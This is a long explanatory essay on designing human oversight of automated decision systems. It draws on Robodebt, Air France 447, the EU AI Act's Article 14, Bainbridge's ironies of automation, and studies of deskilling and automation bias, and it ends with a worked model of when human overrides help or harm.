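Taylor was the kind of person an organisation might hope to have in the loop, because she knew the old process, read the files and noticed the error. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". The following January, the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, told staff that the way they assessed income had not changed. According to The Canberra Times, Taylor wrote back that Campbell had been misled. Senior officials assured Taylor that they were considering her suggestions, but she retired in July 2017 convinced that nothing would change.

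Taylor wanted to follow the law, which required the department to use people's actual fortnightly income. The designers had departed from this requirement, and a caseworker had no power to overrule them. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described the system as "extremely rigid" because its coded rules would stay in place until someone changed them.

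The people who could change the rules had promised large savings, and some of them hid the problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015, Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission. In 2017, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. Wilson had e-mailed about her own concerns over averaging two years earlier. After the Ombudsman reported that the scheme followed the law, ministers used his report to answer their critics.

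The appeals helped individuals but did not change the rule. To appeal, people had to understand the debt well enough to contest it, although the notices did not explain the calculation. When a tribunal member rejected averaging, the department recalculated the appellant's debt from other evidence. The department did not appeal these decisions, though an appeal might have led to a ruling on the method. The tribunal did not publish them, so other people could not easily use them.

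There was plenty of time to correct Robodebt's errors, since some of the alleged debts were years old and recovering the money was not urgent. But the scheme's designers had removed the staff and discretion needed to correct them. Giving Taylor the power to cancel debts would have solved only part of the problem, because many never reached an officer. Somebody also needed the power to suspend the calculation itself.

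### Central control or local judgement

Perrow thought no arrangement of authority would suit a system that is both tightly coupled and complex. He explains in *Accidents, Normal* that tight coupling calls for central control, because the process moves quickly and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. Complexity calls for local judgement, because only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of small failures that combine in unexpected ways. He charts systems by coupling and complexity, and his reasoning leads to a different conclusion about authority for each corner of the chart.

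| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Central control | Both are needed, but they conflict |
| **Loose coupling** | Either can work | Local judgement |

Perrow found that risky systems tended to have too much central control because designers and managers prefer it. The only clear way he saw out of the dilemma was a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

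Perrow classed welfare agencies, like universities, as loosely coupled and complex. On this view, a welfare agency can safely let its caseworkers use their judgement, and Robodebt centralised decisions that did not need to be centralised. But Perrow was thinking about accidents, and a government may have other reasons to centralise benefit decisions, such as treating people equally.

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, thought that an organisation could have both central control and local judgement. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, and called them high reliability organisations. They thought that if everyone was trained in the same goals and procedures, leaders could trust people to make decisions on the spot. On a carrier,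 even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Anyone who notices a problem has to deal with it until it is solved or someone better able to solve it takes over. According to the summary of this research in Leveson, Dulac and colleagues' *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), front-line workers may also have to get round "foolish" rules to keep people safe, especially in a crisis.

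Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations do not refute Perrow's argument, because they were already loosely coupled. They cite the separation that protects aircraft under air traffic control, and the carriers, which the researchers observed in peacetime. In bad weather, the crew could delay flights or send aircraft elsewhere. Safety was also the main goal of these exercises, so people easily agreed on it. Most organisations have other goals that compete with safety, as Robodebt's savings target competed with accuracy.

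They also point out that the sailor's authority is narrow. The sailor can call off a landing but cannot order one, and the conditions for calling one off are fairly simple. Wider local authority can be dangerous when people do not know what others are deciding. The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each made decisions without knowing how they would combine.

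This criticism is convincing, but it barely weakens the case for local authority in loosely coupled systems. If the successful examples all had slack, they support giving people authority where there is slack. They don't show that doing so would be safe in a reactor or a high-speed trading system. Leveson and colleagues add that systems in the same industry can differ greatly, and they quote Perrow's admission that he may have judged some systems' coupling partly from how often they had accidents. Managers therefore need to examine their own process instead of relying on its industry's place on the chart.

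The sailor's one-way authority is also a useful model. If stopping is safe, an organisation can let many people stop a process but only a few restart it. A benefits agency could let any caseworker pause the recovery of a debt, but require a senior officer to approve any new recovery.

### When departures from procedure become dangerous

Local judgement can also cause accidents, even when each departure from the rules makes sense. Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, studied such a case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). On 14 April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighter pilots had flown past to look at them.

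Snook traced the accident partly to what he called practical drift, in which everyday practice gradually moves away from written procedure. It develops in stages:

1. Planners write rules to coordinate every group in an operation.
2. Each group finds that some rules do not suit its daily work and adapts them.
3. The adaptations cause no trouble for a long time, because the groups seldom depend closely on one another.
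4. One day they do, and each group acts as if the others were still following the original rules.

In Iraq, fighters were generally supposed to check the area before other aircraft entered it, but the helicopters routinely went in first. Their crews also used an identification code meant for flights over Turkey, so the helicopters did not give the expected reply when the fighters checked electronically. These habits had been harmless on other days. The fighter pilots expected no friendly aircraft in the area and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones.

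The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose caseworkers discover that their software miscalculates an allowance, and that entering a false start date produces the right payment. The trick helps claimants for years, until the pensions department uses the dates to work out how long people were unemployed. The caseworkers corrected the payments but left no sign that the dates were false.

A ban on departing from procedure would not prevent drift. Dulac and colleagues note that people almost never follow written instructions exactly, and that operators in nuclear plants often have sensible reasons for changing them, given their workload and deadlines. If an organisation forbids every departure, staff may keep making them in secret. Allowing some openly is safer because other people can then find out about them and object.

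Rules also protect people from arbitrary treatment. They let a claimant know in advance what she is entitled to, and give her something to appeal to when an official dislikes her. Robodebt is a good argument for rules, since the law on fortnightly income eventually defeated it. Discretion can also be unfair, even when it only helps people. If caseworkers waive debts for those who argue well, people who are ill or speak little English will pay more.

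An organisation can reduce this danger by separating the power to correct errors from the power to make exceptions. Caseworkers need wide authority to correct a false fact or a misapplied rule, because doing so protects the claimant's rights. Exceptions to a rule that the software has applied correctly need tighter limits, such as a written reason and regular comparison with similar cases.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

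The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for some AI. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used to decide about jobs, credit and public benefits. Developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

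- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is not working properly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

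These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as decisions about benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

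Article 14 deals mainly with what the system makes possible. A developer could provide a working override button to an agency whose managers discipline anyone who presses it. Article 26 partly closes this gap by requiring the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies when a person should override the system, how long they should have, or what protection they get afterwards, so the organisation has to settle these points itself.

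The Act might not have covered Robodebt. Its list of high-risk uses includes reclaiming public benefits, but its introductory text says that the definition of AI should not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's calculation was little more than division and subtraction. Whether an organisation gives staff override powers should therefore not depend on whether its software counts as AI.

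### Adding a person to fix the machine, or to take the blame

Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the mistake of adding a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses. The name comes from lists that engineers have used since the 1950s to compare what "men are better at" with what "machines are better at". A person added to software may defer to it and stop being flexible, or override it at random and make it less consistent, even if such a list puts flexibility under people and consistency under software.

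Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, found a similar pattern in five case studies, ranging from railway safety to automated telephone calls. Lawmakers tried to protect something people valued by simply putting a person into an automated process or taking one out, and often left it less protected than before. Jones contrasts this with a 2005 chess tournament in which players could use computers. Two amateurs beat grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs had a better method of working with theirs. Chess programs have improved enormously since then, so the result is weak evidence of what people could add to one today. It still illustrates how the way people and machines work together can matter more than the skill of either.

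A badly designed role can also harm the person who fills it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, though here the operator absorbs the blame and the system and its makers are protected.

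The operators at Three Mile Island are one of Elish's examples. They made the accident worse, as she acknowledges, but their instruments were misleading, and their managers had put up with a troublesome filter for weeks instead of shutting the plant down to repair it. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on "human error".

She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but it also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little to keep them attentive.

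If a caseworker has 72 seconds to check a debt and no power to cancel it, putting her name on the decision mainly gives the agency someone to blame.

### Terms for an override power

An organisation can avoid much of this by writing down what the person may do. The table gives sample terms for an agency that reclaims overpaid benefits.

| | Sample term |
|---|---|
| **Grounds** | An officer may pause or cancel a debt if the calculation breaks the law, uses doubtful evidence or leaves out something that would change the result. |
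| **Information** | The officer can see the original records and each step of the calculation, and may contact the claimant and the employer. |
| **Time** | The agency collects nothing until the officer has finished. Paused cases do not count against the officer's targets. |
| **Protection** | The agency will not penalise an officer for an honest override with written reasons, even if it turns out to be wrong. |
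| **Record** | The officer records the reason. If 20 overrides in a month have the same reason, the agency suspends that part of the calculation until someone outside the team that designed it has reviewed it. |

The grounds should be broad enough to cover cases nobody foresaw, so the last one does not list particular circumstances. They should also exclude some reasons, such as sympathy for a claimant who resembles the officer. The agency could require a second officer to agree to an exception to a correctly applied rule.

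The officer needs information that the software did not use, or used wrongly. In the student's example, the yearly total would only have confirmed the mistake, while a payslip or a short phone call would have revealed it. The claimant also needs an explanation, because she may be the only person who knows what is missing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear way to have them reviewed, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

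Pausing collection gives the officer time, at little cost if the debt is old. It also removes an incentive to delay, since the agency gets no money while the case is pending. The Royal Commission similarly recommended that staff generally not pursue a debt that is under review or in dispute.

Staff who are allowed to depart from the rules need protection because, as Dulac and colleagues observe, people praise operators who break a rule successfully and punish those whose departure ends badly. Suppose an officer is right in nine overrides out of ten. If the agency reprimands her for the tenth and never reprimands anyone for approving a false debt, her safest choice is to approve every debt. To be fair, reviewers should ask what she knew at the time and examine approvals as well as overrides. They should still penalise dishonesty, such as cancelling a friend's debt.

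With the record, one correction can help other people. Suppose the agency raises 4,000 debts a month and officers check 200 of them at random. They cancel 30, or 15 percent, because the employer gave the wrong dates. About 570 of the 3,800 unchecked debts probably have the same fault. Without a record, the agency would help 30 people and keep pursuing the other 570 or so. If the 200 cases came from complaints instead of a random sample, the agency could not estimate the number this way, but 30 identical faults would still be a good reason to investigate.

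Someone also has to act on the record. The Royal Commission recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback, a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to senior officials, and a body that could audit automated decisions. These measures would have made Taylor's warning harder to ignore, but feedback still leaves the decision with managers, who may have promised savings. An automatic suspension after a fixed number of overrides requires managers to justify restarting the calculation. The agency should also send the record to an outside auditor, so that managers cannot quietly raise that number or tell officers to stop recording their reasons.

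## Keeping the person able to understand and take over

Even if the benefits agency adopts all of these terms, so that its officers can see the records, take their time and cancel a debt without fear, an officer who hasn't worked out a benefit by hand for five years may fail to notice a wrong calculation. She has the authority to correct it but no longer has the knowledge, perhaps because of the software. If this happens often, the case for keeping people gets weaker every year after an organisation installs its software.

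### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about industrial plants. She began with designers who consider operators unreliable and try to eliminate them. These designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. They may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

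Operators who only watch the automation lose practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct back and forth. After a long time watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from a clumsy adjustment. Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which the next generation would not have.

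The operator has to watch for failures that hardly ever happen. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect the failures, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also has to check the decisions of a computer that the company installed because it makes them better than people do. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

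Finally, when an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for that. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

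Bainbridge did not measure how fast these abilities fade, and later research on pilots suggests that some last better than others. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues found that pilots largely kept their manual skills under automation. They got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, which are the skills people need to improvise a remedy.

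Slack makes the problem less serious. Bainbridge thought that people "working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers", and if a decision can wait, an officer who has forgotten a rule can look it up or ask a colleague. But the extra time doesn't help an officer who never suspects a mistake.

### Lost skill, lost awareness and automation bias

An officer who approves a wrong debt may have any of three problems, and each needs a different remedy.

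| | What is wrong | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| **Lost skill** | She can no longer work out the benefit herself | Practice |
| **Lost awareness** | She could work it out, but does not know what the software has done in this case | A clearer display, or time to catch up |
| **Automation bias** | She has the skill and the facts, but accepts the software's figure | Judging the case before seeing the figure |

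Automation bias can also make people miss a problem because the software did not report it. An officer might check only the flagged cases and miss an obvious error in an unflagged one.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, argues that repeated automation bias causes people to lose skills. Each decision to leave a task to the software may be reasonable, but together they deprive the person of practice. Although one problem can lead to another in this way, the remedies are not interchangeable. A training course will not help an officer whose screen hides where the figures came from, and a better screen will not help one who approves every case without looking.

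### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012, after searchers recovered the flight recorders.

Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected. The captain had just gone to rest, so two copilots had to fly by hand, at night and in turbulence. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall.

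| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Automation and instruments | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| **0 seconds** | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnect, and the protection against stalling is lost. | One copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| **11 seconds** | The speed displays are wrong. | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds, and soon asks him several times to descend. |
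| **31 seconds** | The speed display on the left is correct again. | The aircraft is still climbing. |
| **46 seconds** | The stall warning starts, and sounds for 54 seconds. | The copilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
| **1 minute 37 seconds** | The speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
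| **4 minutes 23 seconds** | The recordings end. | Nobody has identified the stall. |

The crew had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The BEA thought that by about two minutes, only a very determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have regained control.

The copilots lacked a skill they needed, flying by hand at high altitude, where an aircraft cruises much closer to a stall than it does lower down. Neither had trained in it, and the BEA noted that pilots get no such practice in normal service. They may never have had this skill, so the accident is weak evidence that skills fade and better evidence that automation can keep people from acquiring them.

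The pilots were also unaware of what was happening. The computers had detected that the speed measurements were inconsistent but did not display this to the crew, who saw only the consequences in a rapidly changing list of messages. The aircraft did not display the angle at which its wings met the air. The stall warning was also misleading, because the computers ignored that angle whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. As a result, late in the fall, lowering the nose made the warning start again, and raising it made the warning stop.

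Automation bias may have contributed. The BEA thinks the copilot at the controls probably tried to follow the flight director, a pair of crossbars that show a pilot where to point the aircraft. The crossbars disappeared and came back several times, and just before the long stall warning they indicated a slight climb. But neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, which was also automated, and crews in earlier incidents had often taken such warnings for false alarms. These pilots needed to know which part of the automation to trust, so telling them to trust it less would not have helped.

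A newcomer may have saved part of the core at Three Mile Island, but a newcomer is of little use without time to find out what has happened. The captain returned without having seen how the trouble began. The BEA says he would have needed to question the copilots about it, which the urgency prevented.

In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal found Air France and Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the companies had blamed pilot error, but the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The court therefore did not treat the pilots as a moral crumple zone. A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023. *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that that court had found some imprudence but no indisputable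 causal link to the crash.

### The endoscopists in Poland

Medicine offers more direct evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

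Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 highly experienced endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

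| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI was introduced** | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| **Afterwards, AI off** | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| **Afterwards, AI on** | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The endoscopists may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

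Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a drop. They could not adjust for everything, because they did not know why 37 percent of the patients had come or how long the endoscopists had spent looking. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which may mean that those initial rates had been high partly by luck. All four centres introduced AI within three weeks of one another, so there was no centre without AI to compare them with. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

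Lack of practice is not an obvious explanation either, because the endoscopists still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Even with AI, they found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced. This could mean there were fewer adenomas to find, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support, and another in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. If the researchers are right, the problem is closer to automation bias than to lost skill, and extra practice might not solve it.

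A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed endoscopists from January 2021 to December 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), reports that detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent improved, and the rest stayed about the same. This study was also observational and covered only one centre, and some of the AI system's developers took part in the research.

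The longer study is somewhat more reassuring about lasting damage, but neither study establishes how AI affects endoscopists' skill. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials. Until there is better evidence, a hospital should measure its doctors' skills without assuming they will decline.

### Experiments with AI assistants

Researchers can study learning more easily than the slow decay of expertise, because they can give some people AI, withhold it from others and test everyone without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school students. Students with access to GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher on mathematics practice problems than those who practised without AI, but 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without it.

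The effect can appear quickly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 585 people fraction problems. People with AI did better while they had it, but solved fewer problems than the control group once they lost it. They also seemed to skip more problems, although that difference was not statistically significant overall. Nobody forgets fractions that quickly, so the participants may have been less willing to make an effort, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect of the endoscopists.

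AI can also leave people less familiar with their own work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students programmed with AI and 26 without. On one task, the AI group averaged 5.9 minutes and the other group 11.4. Immediately after the session, 48 percent of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85 percent of the other group. Two days later, 41 percent of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the other group. Someone who approves an automated decision without knowing it well may likewise have trouble explaining or correcting it later.

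Other experiments have found gains. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to move an average person to about the 84th percentile. These people did the task themselves and the AI commented on it, whereas a student who asks a chatbot for an answer may not do the task at all.

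*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, makes the same distinction between using AI to support practice and using it to avoid practice. The work people produce with AI can be equally good either way. Yao found patterns consistent with this distinction in records of who qualified for supervised contests that ban AI. These records cannot prove what caused the differences, because the programmers chose how to use AI.

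Most of these people were still learning, so the experiments are better evidence about new staff than about a caseworker with twenty years' experience. They support Bainbridge's concern about the next generation. An office may notice no problem until its older staff leave and it finds that their successors never learned to do the work without the software.

### Practice and simulated failures

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Evidence is mixed on whether regular work without automation preserves skill. Okumura and colleagues found no loss of skill where half of the rooms had no AI, but the Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell even though they also worked without AI about half the time.

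Practice on real cases can also harm people. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If that is right, a hospital that turned the AI off for 100 of every 1,000 patients would miss adenomas in about eight more people. A benefits agency can practise more safely, because its staff can compare their results with the software's before anyone acts on them. If ten officers each work out five cases a week by hand, at 20 minutes a case, the practice takes about 17 hours of staff time a week.

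Simulated failures let people practise for emergencies without endangering anyone. But all three pilots of Air France 447 had practised for unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator, and none of them carried out the procedure on the night of the accident. The BEA explains that crews knew the scenario in advance, so the exercise could not prepare them for the surprise. The two copilots had practised stalls in the simulator at low altitude, where they expected the warning and had their response prepared.

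Bainbridge recommended training people with rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. Trainers cannot simulate unforeseen faults, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point by arguing that training, procedures and automation work only because people vary what they do. An exercise that penalises every departure from the script may therefore discourage the improvisation it is meant to prepare people for.

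The cost of training depends on how fast people need to react. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. People can also practise a single response until it is automatic, which gives them time to think. A pilot might learn to hold a safe angle and thrust, and a benefits officer might learn to pause all collections. A benefits agency could run a training exercise on a copy of its system, with a few corrupted records for staff to find.

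### Judging the case before seeing the output

An organisation can reduce automation bias by making people commit to an answer before the software shows its own. If the answers differ, the person has a reason to look again. Budzyń and colleagues mention "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people stop and think, as a possible remedy for endoscopists, but they did not test any.

The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. The people who practised empathic communication worked first and got the AI's comments afterwards, and they improved. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who did more of their own reasoning while the AI was available improved more, but they had chosen to do so and may have been more motivated to begin with. Neither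 experiment tested whether experienced reviewers catch more of a machine's mistakes.

Judging a case before seeing the software's answer also takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Suppose the bank's reviewers together handle 100 cases an hour, spending six minutes on each, and judging first adds two minutes. The bank then needs 13.3 reviewers instead of 10. If it hides the software's answer in only one case in ten, it needs about a third of an extra reviewer. The bank could afford to do this permanently, but doing so may not change how reviewers handle the other nine cases.

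### Displays that show the system's state

A person who takes over needs to know what the system was doing and what has stopped working. The BEA thought showing the aircraft's energy, angle of attack and safe limits would help pilots make sense of a stall warning. It did not test such a display in the crew's situation, so its view is informed opinion.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which software explained a simulated household robot's failures in ordinary language. Inexperienced users were better at correcting a failure when they got an explanation, especially one that included the reason, such as an object being too far away. The explanations were right about 90 percent of the time.

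The other 10 percent are one drawback of such displays. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which added to the confusion. A person who relies on a display also needs a way to check it, such as access to the original records.

Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a car's brake drags, cruise control can add power to hold the speed, so the driver may not notice until the brake overheats. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and to report unusual corrections before the systems reached their limits. Software that estimates missing earnings should label each estimate and alert staff if it starts estimating far more often.

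More information does not always help operators. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing lights confuse them, and that people who have learned to depend on a computer display may struggle if it fails in an emergency. She also wondered whether a display could be so easy to read that operators would learn little from it. If people have to follow each decision in detail, the computer must use a method and speed they can follow, even if another method would work better. An organisation that won't accept this limit should not expect its reviewers to check the software's reasoning.

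### Signs of decay that a manager can check

A manager can look for each problem separately.

| What to check | Worrying result | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary cases without the software, under supervision** | People do much worse than they did before | Lost skill |
| **Explaining a case they approved an hour ago** | They cannot say what the decision was based on | Lost awareness |
| **An unannounced takeover exercise** | They need longer than the process can wait | Lost skill or awareness |
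| **Answers before and after seeing the software's** | They give up correct answers for its wrong ones | Automation bias |
| **Who has done the work by hand** | Only a few people, who will leave soon | A future shortage of skill |

People's work with AI is a poor guide to what they can do alone. When Wu and colleagues used scores from the AI-assisted puzzles to predict how people who had asked for help would do without it, the predictions were too high. An organisation should therefore test people without the software, and preferably start before introducing it, to have a baseline for later results.

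Small samples can make a doctor's performance appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose an endoscopist finds adenomas in 28 of 100 patients one quarter and 22 of 100 the next. Even if nothing has changed, chance will produce a rise or fall at least this large about a third of the time. Budzyń and colleagues did not have enough examinations to judge individual doctors reliably. A hospital can combine results from several doctors or wait for more cases, but waiting may let a real decline continue.

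People may also perform better in a test than in their daily work. The BEA found that crews generally knew what inspectors expected, even on unscheduled inspections, and avoided showing bad habits. Managers can judge daily performance more realistically by mixing test cases into normal work, after telling staff they will do so. They should use only a few, since Bainbridge warned that people stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often.

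The agency can list the officers who still know how to do the work by hand without testing anyone. If only two of its thirty officers have ever calculated a benefit without the software, those two need time to teach the others before retiring.

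## Testing whether human corrections improve the outcome

Even an officer who can still calculate a benefit by hand may make the agency's decisions worse. She will correct some of the software's mistakes but also overturn some correct decisions, so an agency that counts only the mistakes she corrects will always conclude that she is useful.

### Counting corrections and new mistakes

The effect of overrides depends on three rates:

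- the error rate, which is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong
- the catch rate, which is the share of those wrong decisions that people put right
- the spoiling rate, which is the share of the software's correct decisions that people wrongly overturn.

They give the number of mistakes that people correct and the number they add:

*errors corrected = decisions × error rate × catch rate*

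*decisions spoiled = decisions × (1 − error rate) × spoiling rate*

*net benefit = (errors corrected × cost of a missed error) − (decisions spoiled × cost of a spoiled decision) − cost of review*

Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions and 3 percent are wrong. Reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors and overturn 2 percent of the correct decisions.

| | Software was right | Software was wrong |
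|---|---|---|
| **All decisions** | 9,700 | 300 |
| **Reviewers leave the decision alone** | 9,506 | 120 errors missed |
| **Reviewers overturn it** | 194 decisions spoiled | 180 errors corrected |

Without reviewers, the agency would make 300 mistakes. With them it makes 314, and it also has to pay them. The reviewers fix 180 mistakes, but even though they leave 98 percent of the 9,700 correct decisions alone, they spoil the other 194. To break even on mistakes, they would have to spoil no more than 180, or about 1.86 percent.

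A manager can reach the same answer from the overrides alone. Of the 374 overrides, 180 (48 percent) were right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overrides help only when more than half of them are right.

Missed errors and spoiled decisions often differ in cost. If a missed error costs five times as much as a spoiled decision, the 180 corrections are worth 900 spoiled decisions, and the net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 706 spoiled decisions. The break-even spoiling rate rises to about 9.3 percent, and only one override in six has to be right. If a spoiled decision costs $100, the overrides save $70,600. If each of the 10,000 reviews takes six minutes and staff cost $40 an hour, reviewing costs $40,000, which leaves $30,600.

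Managers should decide how much weight to give each kind of error before they see any data, because that choice can reverse the result. They should also ask the people affected, since a claimant may consider a wrongly stopped payment more serious than the agency does.

As software becomes more accurate, people need to be more selective about overriding it, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil. If wrongly overriding a correct decision does as much harm as missing an error, and people still catch 60 percent of errors, the share of correct decisions they can override before doing more harm than good falls quickly.

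| Software's error rate | Errors corrected per 10,000 decisions | Highest spoiling rate that breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| **3 percent** | 180 | 1.86 percent |
| **1 percent** | 60 | 0.61 percent |
| **0.1 percent** | 6 | 0.06 percent |

An agency that improves its software without changing how its reviewers work may therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Ozdaglar, 2026) shows mathematically how a more capable AI can make a person less accurate. If the person and the AI use the same evidence and the person does not allow for this, she counts it twice. For example, a reviewer may suspect fraud because of a foreign address, then feel surer when she sees a high fraud score based mostly on the same address.

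### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

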